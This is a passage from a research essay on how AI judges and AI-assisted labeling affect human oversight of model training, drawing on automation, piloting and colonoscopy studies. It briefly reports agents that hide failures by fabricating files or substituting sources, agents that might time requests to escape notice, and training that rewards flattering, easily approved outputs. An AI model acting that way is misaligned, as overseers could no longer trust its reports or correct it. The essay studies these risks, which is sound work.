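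Another experiment points to the opposite conclusion. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center, while the computer did different parts of the work. A fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), reports that people recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Yet they were more aware of the situation when the computer selected among the options for them. Researchers therefore can't say with confidence which part of a task a person has to keep doing to stay alert.

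Letting people choose what to automate hasn't solved the problem either. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), Idaho National Laboratory researchers tested four levels of automation in a simulated chemical plant. More automation improved performance in normal conditions but led to poorer awareness and poorer performance after a fault. One version let people decide which tasks to hand over. They performed better in normal conditions than with a fixed middle level of automation, but they were no more aware and handled faults no better.

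Most of the evidence comes from students or other novices, and expert operators may behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested experienced operators in a full nuclear-plant simulator and didn't find the trade-off. On their measure, awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had few crews and that the operators' own ratings showed signs that they were out of the loop. They also objected that the failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the computerized procedures that helped the operators kept working. They conceded that their own meta-analysis lacked experienced operators in realistic settings, and that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real work.

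The objection about the valve also applies to AI feedback. A researcher who uses a reliable AI judge to look for faults in an assistant is in the same position as those operators, and may well do better with more automation. The simulator study didn't test anything like the harder case, in which the researcher has been relying on a judge that is wrong.

These experiments are also limited by their length. Kaber and Endsley's students did four ten-minute trials, which is long enough to lose track of what is happening on a screen but much too short to lose a skill, let alone to produce a generation of operators who never had it. So the experiments mainly support Bainbridge's point about the sense of the current state, and provide little evidence about how fast a skill fades or whether newcomers can acquire it by watching.

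### From control rooms to preference labels

A reviewer who approves or rejects an AI judge's labels is a passive information processor in Kaber and Endsley's sense.

In the rental deposit example, a labeler who has to choose between the two answers might wonder whether the law differs between countries, and might click on the link to the template letter. A reviewer sees that the judge picked A, along with a paragraph explaining that A is more complete and gives a useful resource. The reviewer can accept this without asking about the country or opening the link. A very careful reviewer would compare the answers before looking at the verdict, but then the judge has saved no work on that item. Bainbridge cites a study of this problem in which system performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

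Bai and colleagues had a related worry that Constitutional AI would make it easier to deploy systems "that have not been thoroughly tested and *observed* by humans" (emphasis theirs). They added that developers might then release models with unforeseen failures. They also wrote that using AI to supervise AI automates decisions further and quite possibly obscures them.

Their warning is about a developer who hasn't seen a failure, whereas Bainbridge was mostly concerned with an operator who no longer knows what to do about one. But if people learn to recognize failures by seeing many of them, less exposure today would mean less ability later. Human labeling provided some exposure because somebody at least glanced at both answers in every comparison. With AI labels, a developer has to arrange and pay for people to read outputs, and this work is easy to cut when a deadline approaches.

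### How tired approval could become a training signal

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people miss errors, training could then make those errors harder to notice. They write mainly about people who use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way. Users who face one request after another often stop reading what they approve.

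The argument runs as follows:

1. A tired user approves an agent's plan without studying it.
2. The developer records the approval as a sign that the plan was good.
3. Training on such records makes the agent more likely to produce plans that people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These plans give users less reason to stop and think, so their checking gets worse, and the next round of approvals is even less informative.

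A made-up example shows how this could change what training rewards. Suppose an agent can present the same plan either in full, including a step that deletes some old files, or as a two-line summary. Alert users approve the full version 80 percent of the time but the summary only 50 percent of the time, because they want to know more. Tired users approve the full version 70 percent of the time, because reading it is a chore, and the summary 95 percent of the time. If approval counts as success, training favors the summary once tired users handle more than about 55 percent of the requests. This can happen without the developer intending it, if approval is used to measure quality when it no longer reflects quality.

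Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which an agent learns which failures people are likely to notice. It could then choose its explanations or time its requests to hide a problem. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't measure it. They cite evidence for some of its parts, including reports of approval fatigue and research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Showing that the whole loop occurs would require following an agent through several rounds of training on real approvals and measuring whether that training made users' checking worse. Their suggested remedies include rest breaks and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them.

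Mitchell and colleagues think the shift to RLAIF makes human feedback less likely to keep correcting models. But an AI judge doesn't get tired, so replacing human approvals with its labels removes the effect of tiredness on those approvals. Tiredness can still affect the results where developers use people to set up or test the judge. Lee and colleagues, for example, used human labels to choose their judge's instructions. If inattentive people who favored confident answers had made those labels, the researchers might have picked a judge with the same bias and applied it to every comparison in the training data.

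### How far the comparison holds

In Bainbridge's plant, the person who loses practice is the one who has to take over, but in AI training they are often different people. Contract labelers made most of the comparisons and generally had no power to stop a training run or change its data. The labelers also changed over time. Bai and colleagues trained on labels collected when they worked mainly with people on Upwork and Mechanical Turk, then used other workers, from a company called Surge AI, for the final tests. The researchers who would have to step in lose little practice when an AI judge replaces such labelers.

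Labelers also got little of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need in order to learn. A plant operator who turns a valve sees the temperature change, but a labeler who picks answer A usually moves on without finding out whether it was the better choice or how the label affected the model. Someone could label for a year and become quick at applying the instructions without learning much about how models go wrong.

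This weakens the claim that the loss of labeling jobs alone destroys people's ability to oversee AI. But the researchers learned from the labels too. They wrote instructions, trained a model on the results, read its replies and revised the instructions, so they could see how their changes affected the model. To trace evasive replies back to the labelers, Anthropic's team needed to know both how the model behaved and what the labelers had been choosing.

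Researchers can also learn from an AI judge's labels. By reading the outputs, Bai and colleagues noticed harshness and stock reassurance in their overtrained assistants, even though the training used no human labels for harmlessness. This is good evidence that researchers can oversee what people haven't labeled, at least when the fault is visible in the replies.

It is harder to know whether the next team would do as well. Many of the Constitutional AI researchers had also worked on Anthropic's study of human feedback, published earlier in 2022, and already knew what evasive and overcautious replies looked like and how they get into the data. In Bainbridge's terms, they were the former manual operators. A researcher who joins now may never work with a large set of human labels, and the Constitutional AI experiment doesn't show whether that person would have spotted the same problem. Bainbridge's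 point about the next generation therefore applies to AI training as a question to investigate, since there is no direct evidence yet that newer researchers are worse at spotting such problems.

Bainbridge's point about the current state of the plant applies much less to preference labels, which don't change while a person reads them. A team can stop a training run, keep a copy of the model from each stage and spend a week on a puzzling batch of comparisons. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The experiments on slow recovery tested people who had to act at once, so they are weak evidence that a researcher with a week to spare will fail.

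A pause helps only if somebody has a reason to call one. Reading all 182,831 of the AI judge's comparisons in the Constitutional AI experiment, at one minute each, would take one person more than 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, so people will read a sample, which may miss a rare fault. A fault can also stay hidden the way the 747's engine trouble did. If a judge slightly favors confident answers, the preference model's scores still go up throughout training and every chart looks healthy.

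People also face time pressure again once the model is in use. Agents edit files and move money while people watch, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to assess these actions as they happen, because testing beforehand can't cover every sequence. Users of agents resemble plant operators much more than labelers do. They often have the authority to stop the agent, they lose touch with the task as the agent does more of it, and some of the agent's actions are irreversible.

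The remaining problem is Bainbridge's impossible task, checking a system that judges better than the person checking it. The problem is mild for many ordinary chat replies. Developers adopted AI judges largely because they are cheap, and a person with enough time can still form a reasonable opinion about which of two answers is more helpful. The problem is serious for work that few people can assess. Bai and colleagues wanted AI help with supervision partly because they expected models to match or exceed people at more tasks, but they said this would work only if the supervising model kept up in ability and stayed aligned with human goals. Checking whether it has requires someone who can judge at least some of the answers without its help. More time doesn't give that ability to a reviewer who never learned the subject, or who learned it years ago and has approved the judge's verdicts ever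 since.

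## The view that people should judge less often, with AI help and on chosen cases

Other researchers want people to keep judging model outputs, but less often and with AI support. They propose two methods. In AI-assisted judging, a model helps the labeler decide, for example by listing possible faults in an answer. In case selection, an AI judge labels most comparisons and people label the rest.

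Both methods depend on people and models making different mistakes. A labeler who is right less often than the AI judge can still improve the labels by being right where the judge is wrong. That would ease Bainbridge's impossible task, because nobody would have to judge better than the machine overall. Google DeepMind argues for both methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but warns about over-reliance on assistance. If a model gives labelers an answer with a persuasive explanation, they may always defer to it, which would leave little reason to have them.

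### A critic that looks for bugs first

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of AI-assisted judging at OpenAI. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then write comments on particular passages. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks only how the file's path begins, and CriticGPT points out that a folder with a name that starts the same way would also pass.

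Training a model to critique code is easier if somebody already knows what is wrong with the code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model sometimes missed the bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps.

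For comparison, contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with natural errors, people preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

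CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, which could lead a labeler to mark down good code. Longer lists of comments included more real bugs but also more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments instead of a blank form. Their reviews covered more real problems than unaided reviews did. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs contained fewer invented problems but were no more complete. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mostly by filtering CriticGPT's comments.

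The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second labelers marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6 percent of the time. People getting better at seeing faults may not explain the whole difference. The critic also chose which answers they saw, and those may have been worse than average. Some people may also have accepted a problem that wasn't there.

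The code in this study was mostly short, and the researchers didn't test whether training an assistant on the improved labels made it better. They warned that critics could remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent new ones.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what to show a labeler. In this Google DeepMind study, people judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. One group of labelers worked without this output, and nine other groups saw different parts of it.

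The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least sure of itself:

| What labelers saw | Correct overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other two figures in its row. With the full explanation, labelers did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. They also relied too much on the AI when they saw its overall verdict and confidence level without its reasoning. When they saw the verdict alone, they did somewhat worse on the AI's errors, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

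Only search results and quotations clearly raised overall accuracy without making people less accurate where the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which labelers read one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This neither helped nor misled them, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it.

Labelers relied too much on the AI even though both the instructions and the screen warned them that it could be wrong. In another round, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still agreed with it when it was wrong.

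Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of labelers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1 percent, slightly above accuracy with quotations in the first round. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence levels reduced accuracy to 70.0 percent. So practice may have helped these labelers as much as the best assistance. But the experiment compared whole groups rather than following individuals, so part of the rise could have come from better labelers returning.

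### Newer models, same problem

Rishub Jain, joint first author on the DeepMind study, led two follow-ups in 2026 with other researchers. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 participants on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. But they improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

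They also tried splitting each item into smaller questions and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced questions about the gardening advice, so nobody was asked about the AI's behavior.

The second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest warning about assistance. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people voted on each item. The majority was right 62.5 percent of the time without help and 61.7 percent of the time when people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. These averages are close because the help raised people's accuracy on items Sonnet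 got right but lowered it from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on items Sonnet got wrong, where a correction would have been useful.

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by shuffling the three answers and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, on a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. The experiment did not establish that the assistance caused the differences between groups, but the pattern matches the DeepMind results.

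Assistance doesn't always have this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers a legal task in which people check whether a case meets a set of requirements. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from accepting correct ones than they lost from following wrong ones. On most requirements, they did better than the AI alone. Perhaps a wrong recommendation is easier to spot when the reviewer has a specific requirement to check. A labeler choosing the more helpful of two answers usually has no such requirement.

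### How a comparison reaches a person

Case selection needs a signal that tells the developer where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. The DeepMind study used the fact-checker's agreement with itself:

1. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average.
2. They took the majority verdict as the AI's label, and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.
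3. If the confidence was above 62 percent, they kept the AI's label.
4. Otherwise, people judged the sentence and their majority vote became the label.

People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent. A simple formula gives the size of the gain:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

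On the 280 sentences, the people's majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, so the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. When people judged those sentences with quotations to help them, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, though some of the people had taken part before and may have improved with practice. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

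Preference labels need a somewhat different signal. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study from Microsoft, looked for AI labels that don't fit with the rest:

1. An AI judge, in this case GPT-4o, labels every comparison.
2. The developer trains a preference model on those labels and uses it to score the same answers.
3. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the score of the answer the judge rejected from the score of the answer it chose, then ranks the comparisons by this gap.
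4. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels, so the developer trusts it. If the gap is very negative, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. People label comparisons from the doubtful region just above the very negative ones.
6. The developer trains a new preference model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, giving the human ones extra weight, and repeats the process.

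Suppose the judge chose answer A over answer B in the rental deposit example, but the preference model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The gap is −0.5. The preference model learned from the judge's own labels but ranks this pair the other way, so the pair is a good candidate for a person to check.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons from Anthropic's early work and on a set of summaries. People supplied 6 percent of the labels for the first set and 7 percent for the second. On new comparisons, agreement with human choices rose from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent on Anthropic's data, and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent on the summaries. When the researchers had people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons instead, agreement barely improved.

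Assistants trained on the selected data also did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels. On Anthropic's data, they beat the starting model 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for all-human labels and 49.2 percent for AI labels alone. An AI judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

Developers can also get more from each human label by showing it to the AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the judges received the human labelers' guidelines and up to eight comparisons that people had already labeled. Choosing which cases go to people is also in commercial use outside assistant training. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that has a model answer easy items directly and reason about harder ones, and sends people the cases where the model's answers are least reliable. It treats the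 human label as correct, although people can be inconsistent about subjective rules.

### Confident mistakes that nobody checks

A judge can be wrong and sure of itself. If a developer selects cases by the judge's uncertainty, these errors never reach a person.

In the DeepMind study, the fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and more than half of those errors, about 125, were among the 1,638 sentences accepted without human review. Sending every sentence to people wouldn't have been better, because they were less accurate than the AI on the sentences it was confident about. But the selection rule gave the researchers no way to discover those 125 errors, which they knew about only because they already had careful human labels for every sentence.

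RLTHF uses a different signal but can fail in a similar way. If the AI judge favors answers with dead web links, as Anthropic's early labelers often did, the preference model will learn the same bias. The gap will then be large and positive, so RLTHF will treat the bad labels as the most trustworthy. It is better at finding a judge's occasional mistakes than its consistent biases.

The AI's confidence may also be a poor guide to its errors. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the deception tasks, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a score of about 0.5. Across all their tasks, selection raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, and their experiment was too small to show that a gain of this size was real.

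Shi and colleagues calculated how much a perfect selection rule could gain over the better partner. The limit is the smaller of two shares, the items that only the people got right and the items that only the AI got right. Only the unaided people were right on 12.7 percent of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent. A perfect rule would therefore have raised accuracy by 12.7 points, from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, signal and source of human labels. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

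This is a poor result for today's selection rules, but it is also a reason to keep people involved. The errors of people and a model overlapped less than those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, so a second AI judge would have been less useful than people for correcting errors.

A developer can guard against confident errors by also sending people a random sample of all comparisons, including those the judge labels with high confidence. If a judge labels 100,000 comparisons and gets 3 percent wrong because it favors answers with dead links, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of these errors. Labelers who judged the sample without seeing the AI's verdict would have a fair chance of noticing the pattern. Having people label randomly chosen comparisons did little to improve the data in the RLTHF experiment, but the purpose here is to find the judge's errors.

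Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues include a small check of this kind. Before relying on the judge, they ask people about fewer than 0.1 percent of the comparisons, chosen from those where its labels look most trustworthy. If people often disagree with its labels, the developer rewrites the judge's instructions. This should reveal a judge that has misunderstood the task, but such a small sample could easily miss a bias that affects only some kinds of answer.

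### When a combination beats the better partner

A broader objection is that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

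| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI help improved people's scores, but on average a developer who cared only about the score would have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, people alone identified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent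 of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together only 69 percent.

Preference labeling means choosing between options, and AI judges are now better than ordinary labelers at many kinds of it. These results suggest that, in those cases, people judging with AI help would produce worse labels than the AI judge alone. The problem has persisted as AI has improved. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' October 2026 update, used AI agents to collect and analyze studies of generative AI. It found an average effect of −0.35 for people working with AI, compared with the better of the two alone.

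These averages are much weaker evidence against case selection, because in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, which is encouraging but not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

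Developers also want people to catch the AI judge's errors, not only to supply labels. Gaube and colleagues treat catching an AI's errors as a separate and less demanding goal than having the human and AI together outperform either one alone. A labeler who slightly lowers average accuracy but reveals that the judge rewards dead links may be well worth paying. But this depends on the labeler's ability to catch the judge's errors, which assistance reduced in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

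People may also do badly because these experiments give them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. When people saw AI explanations without this feedback, the average effect against the better partner was −0.31. When they got both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, although that estimate is uncertain. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback and none tested its effect directly, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Still, preference labelers rarely find out whether they chose well, so their situation is closer to that of the people who did badly.

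### What labelers would still practice

AI-assisted judging and case selection take away different parts of a labeler's practice. A contractor who starts from CriticGPT's comments practices deciding whether reported bugs are real, but gets little practice finding unreported ones. The contractor's role is then close to that of Kaber and Endsley's passive information processor. Showing the labeler quotations without a verdict should preserve more of the skill, because the labeler still has to weigh the evidence, although the AI has found it.

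Shi and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgment before they see any advice. This would preserve their practice at judging but save little of the work.

No one knows whether assisted labelers get worse at working alone. The last round of the DeepMind study was open to people who had worked with the fact-checker before, and its unaided group still did better than earlier unaided groups, so a few hours of assistance probably didn't do much harm. But the researchers weren't testing for lost skill, and a labeler's job can last for months.

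With case selection, people still make the whole judgment, but they see fewer cases and a different mix of them. If people supply 6 percent of the labels, a developer needs about one labeler for every 17 it had before, or can keep more of them and give each much less to do. The remaining cases are also unusual. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 40 percent of the sentences it was unsure about and about 8 percent of the others. Someone who has worked only on cases the AI was unsure about may expect faults everywhere and flag too many ordinary answers. They may also forget what a typical good answer looks like and find subtle departures from it harder to notice.

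Hard cases are poor teaching material for another reason. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback and badly from noisy feedback. Even careful labelers may disagree about the most doubtful comparisons, so there is often no reliable feedback to give. A random sample would help here too, because it would keep some ordinary cases in the labelers' work. Researchers could test this by giving one group only hard comparisons and another group a mix of hard and ordinary ones, then measuring both groups' d' on new comparisons of both kinds.

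## Does skill at judging fade without practice?

Checking a model trained with AI feedback requires people who can still recognize a bad answer, perhaps years after they last labeled one. Bainbridge thought that operators lose such skills when they stop using them. Some researchers want people to label only selected cases, which would work only if that small amount of practice is enough to maintain the skill.

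Psychologists have studied skill loss since the early twentieth century, mostly with tasks that have little in common with labeling. Studies of pilots and doctors are more relevant because automation took over part of their work while they stayed in the job.

### How quickly people lose unused skills

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 53 articles that had tested people before and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral thesis, sets out their results. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores in a group are spread. After a loss of 1, someone who was average at the end of training would do better than only about 16 percent of the original group. (This is not the d' that measures sensitivity.)

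| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

People lost less skill after one to three months than after a week, probably because the studies used different tasks. About half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, so the table is a poor guide to how a researcher who last labeled in 2023 would do now.

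Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (1.02) than in speed (0.33). Labeling is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, so skill at it may fade more than a skill like typing. But the tasks in the review included memorizing nonsense syllables and detecting letters, whereas someone judging an answer about rental deposits can draw on reading skills and general knowledge they use every day.

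Training for real jobs seems to last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. According to Tatel, it also found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, though one of its three measures of complexity showed the opposite.

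Tatel reran the 1998 analysis using only skills that involve physical movement. The loss of accuracy within the first week was 0.13, compared with 1.01 for all tasks in the original. This suggests that mental tasks caused much of the early loss in the original review, although Tatel also drew on a different set of studies. A journal version of the work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who rarely use a physical skill lose half of the accuracy they gained from training in about six and a half months, and half of the speed they gained in about 13 months. These estimates don't apply directly to judging text.

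People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes a 1906 experiment in which a psychologist named Swift practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. He had lost some speed but regained it in much less time than he had first needed to reach it. A developer that employs former labelers may therefore be able to bring them back to their old standard fairly quickly, if it knows in advance that it will need them.

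### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Most of these experiments tested people who had stopped doing a task altogether. Airline pilots keep working, but automation does much of the flying, so they are more like researchers who supervise an AI judge. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without its automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time.

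The 16 pilots could still control the aircraft well, though only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells pilots how to steer, turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival with both off, they left their assigned course only once in 48 attempts. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times, compared with once when the autopilot was flying, but the difference between conditions wasn't statistically significant.

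The 16 pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them had practiced recently. Fifteen could still tune the older radio equipment, but the pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land has to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

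Casner and colleagues also turned off the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they didn't always find out what it was. When an altimeter failed, 11 pilots checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. A reviewer of AI labels could likewise notice that a batch of labels looks odd without working out which instruction to the judge is causing it.

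Pilots who had practiced recognizing instrument faults in their regular training did no better than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suggested that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

The pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but wandering thoughts could also have caused the errors that day without any loss of skill over the years. A more basic limitation is that the study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows that they navigated badly but not how much worse they had become.

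*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides better evidence about practice. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school, which fits the rules that require pilots to have flown recently.

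Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills hold up well, but they counted only large errors. Haslbeck and Hoermann, whose result seems to contradict this, measured how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. Pilots may lose some precision well before they start making dangerous mistakes. If judging works in a similar way, a researcher who labeled thousands of comparisons years ago may now be less accurate than a colleague who labeled far fewer last month.

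### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

The best-known evidence about AI's effect on this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when doctors who regularly used such a system worked without it.

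Four centers in Poland introduced the AI in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

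| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection of adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centers. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were still 0.69 times what they had been.

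The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the AI was introduced, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Doctors may have lost skill that the AI didn't fully make up for, or something else may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find in all examinations during those months.

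A change in caseload could also explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. If 40 percent of the earlier patients had an adenoma but only 32 percent of the later ones did, doctors would have found one in about 70 percent of affected patients in both periods, with no loss of skill. The adjustment for age and sex could correct for only part of a change in the mix of patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of them.

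Budzyń and colleagues also point out that some of the decline might have happened without the AI, because unusually high rates tend to come back down by chance. The centers with the highest detection rates before they introduced the AI had the largest falls, including one that dropped by 12 points from almost 40 percent.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether three months could erode decades of experience and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. There is some evidence for this. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI help. A doctor who gets used to waiting for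 the AI's marker may search less carefully when the AI is off.

In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when AI reliably does part of the job, perhaps spending less effort on spotting polyps and more on examining every part of the bowel. This shift becomes unsafe if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

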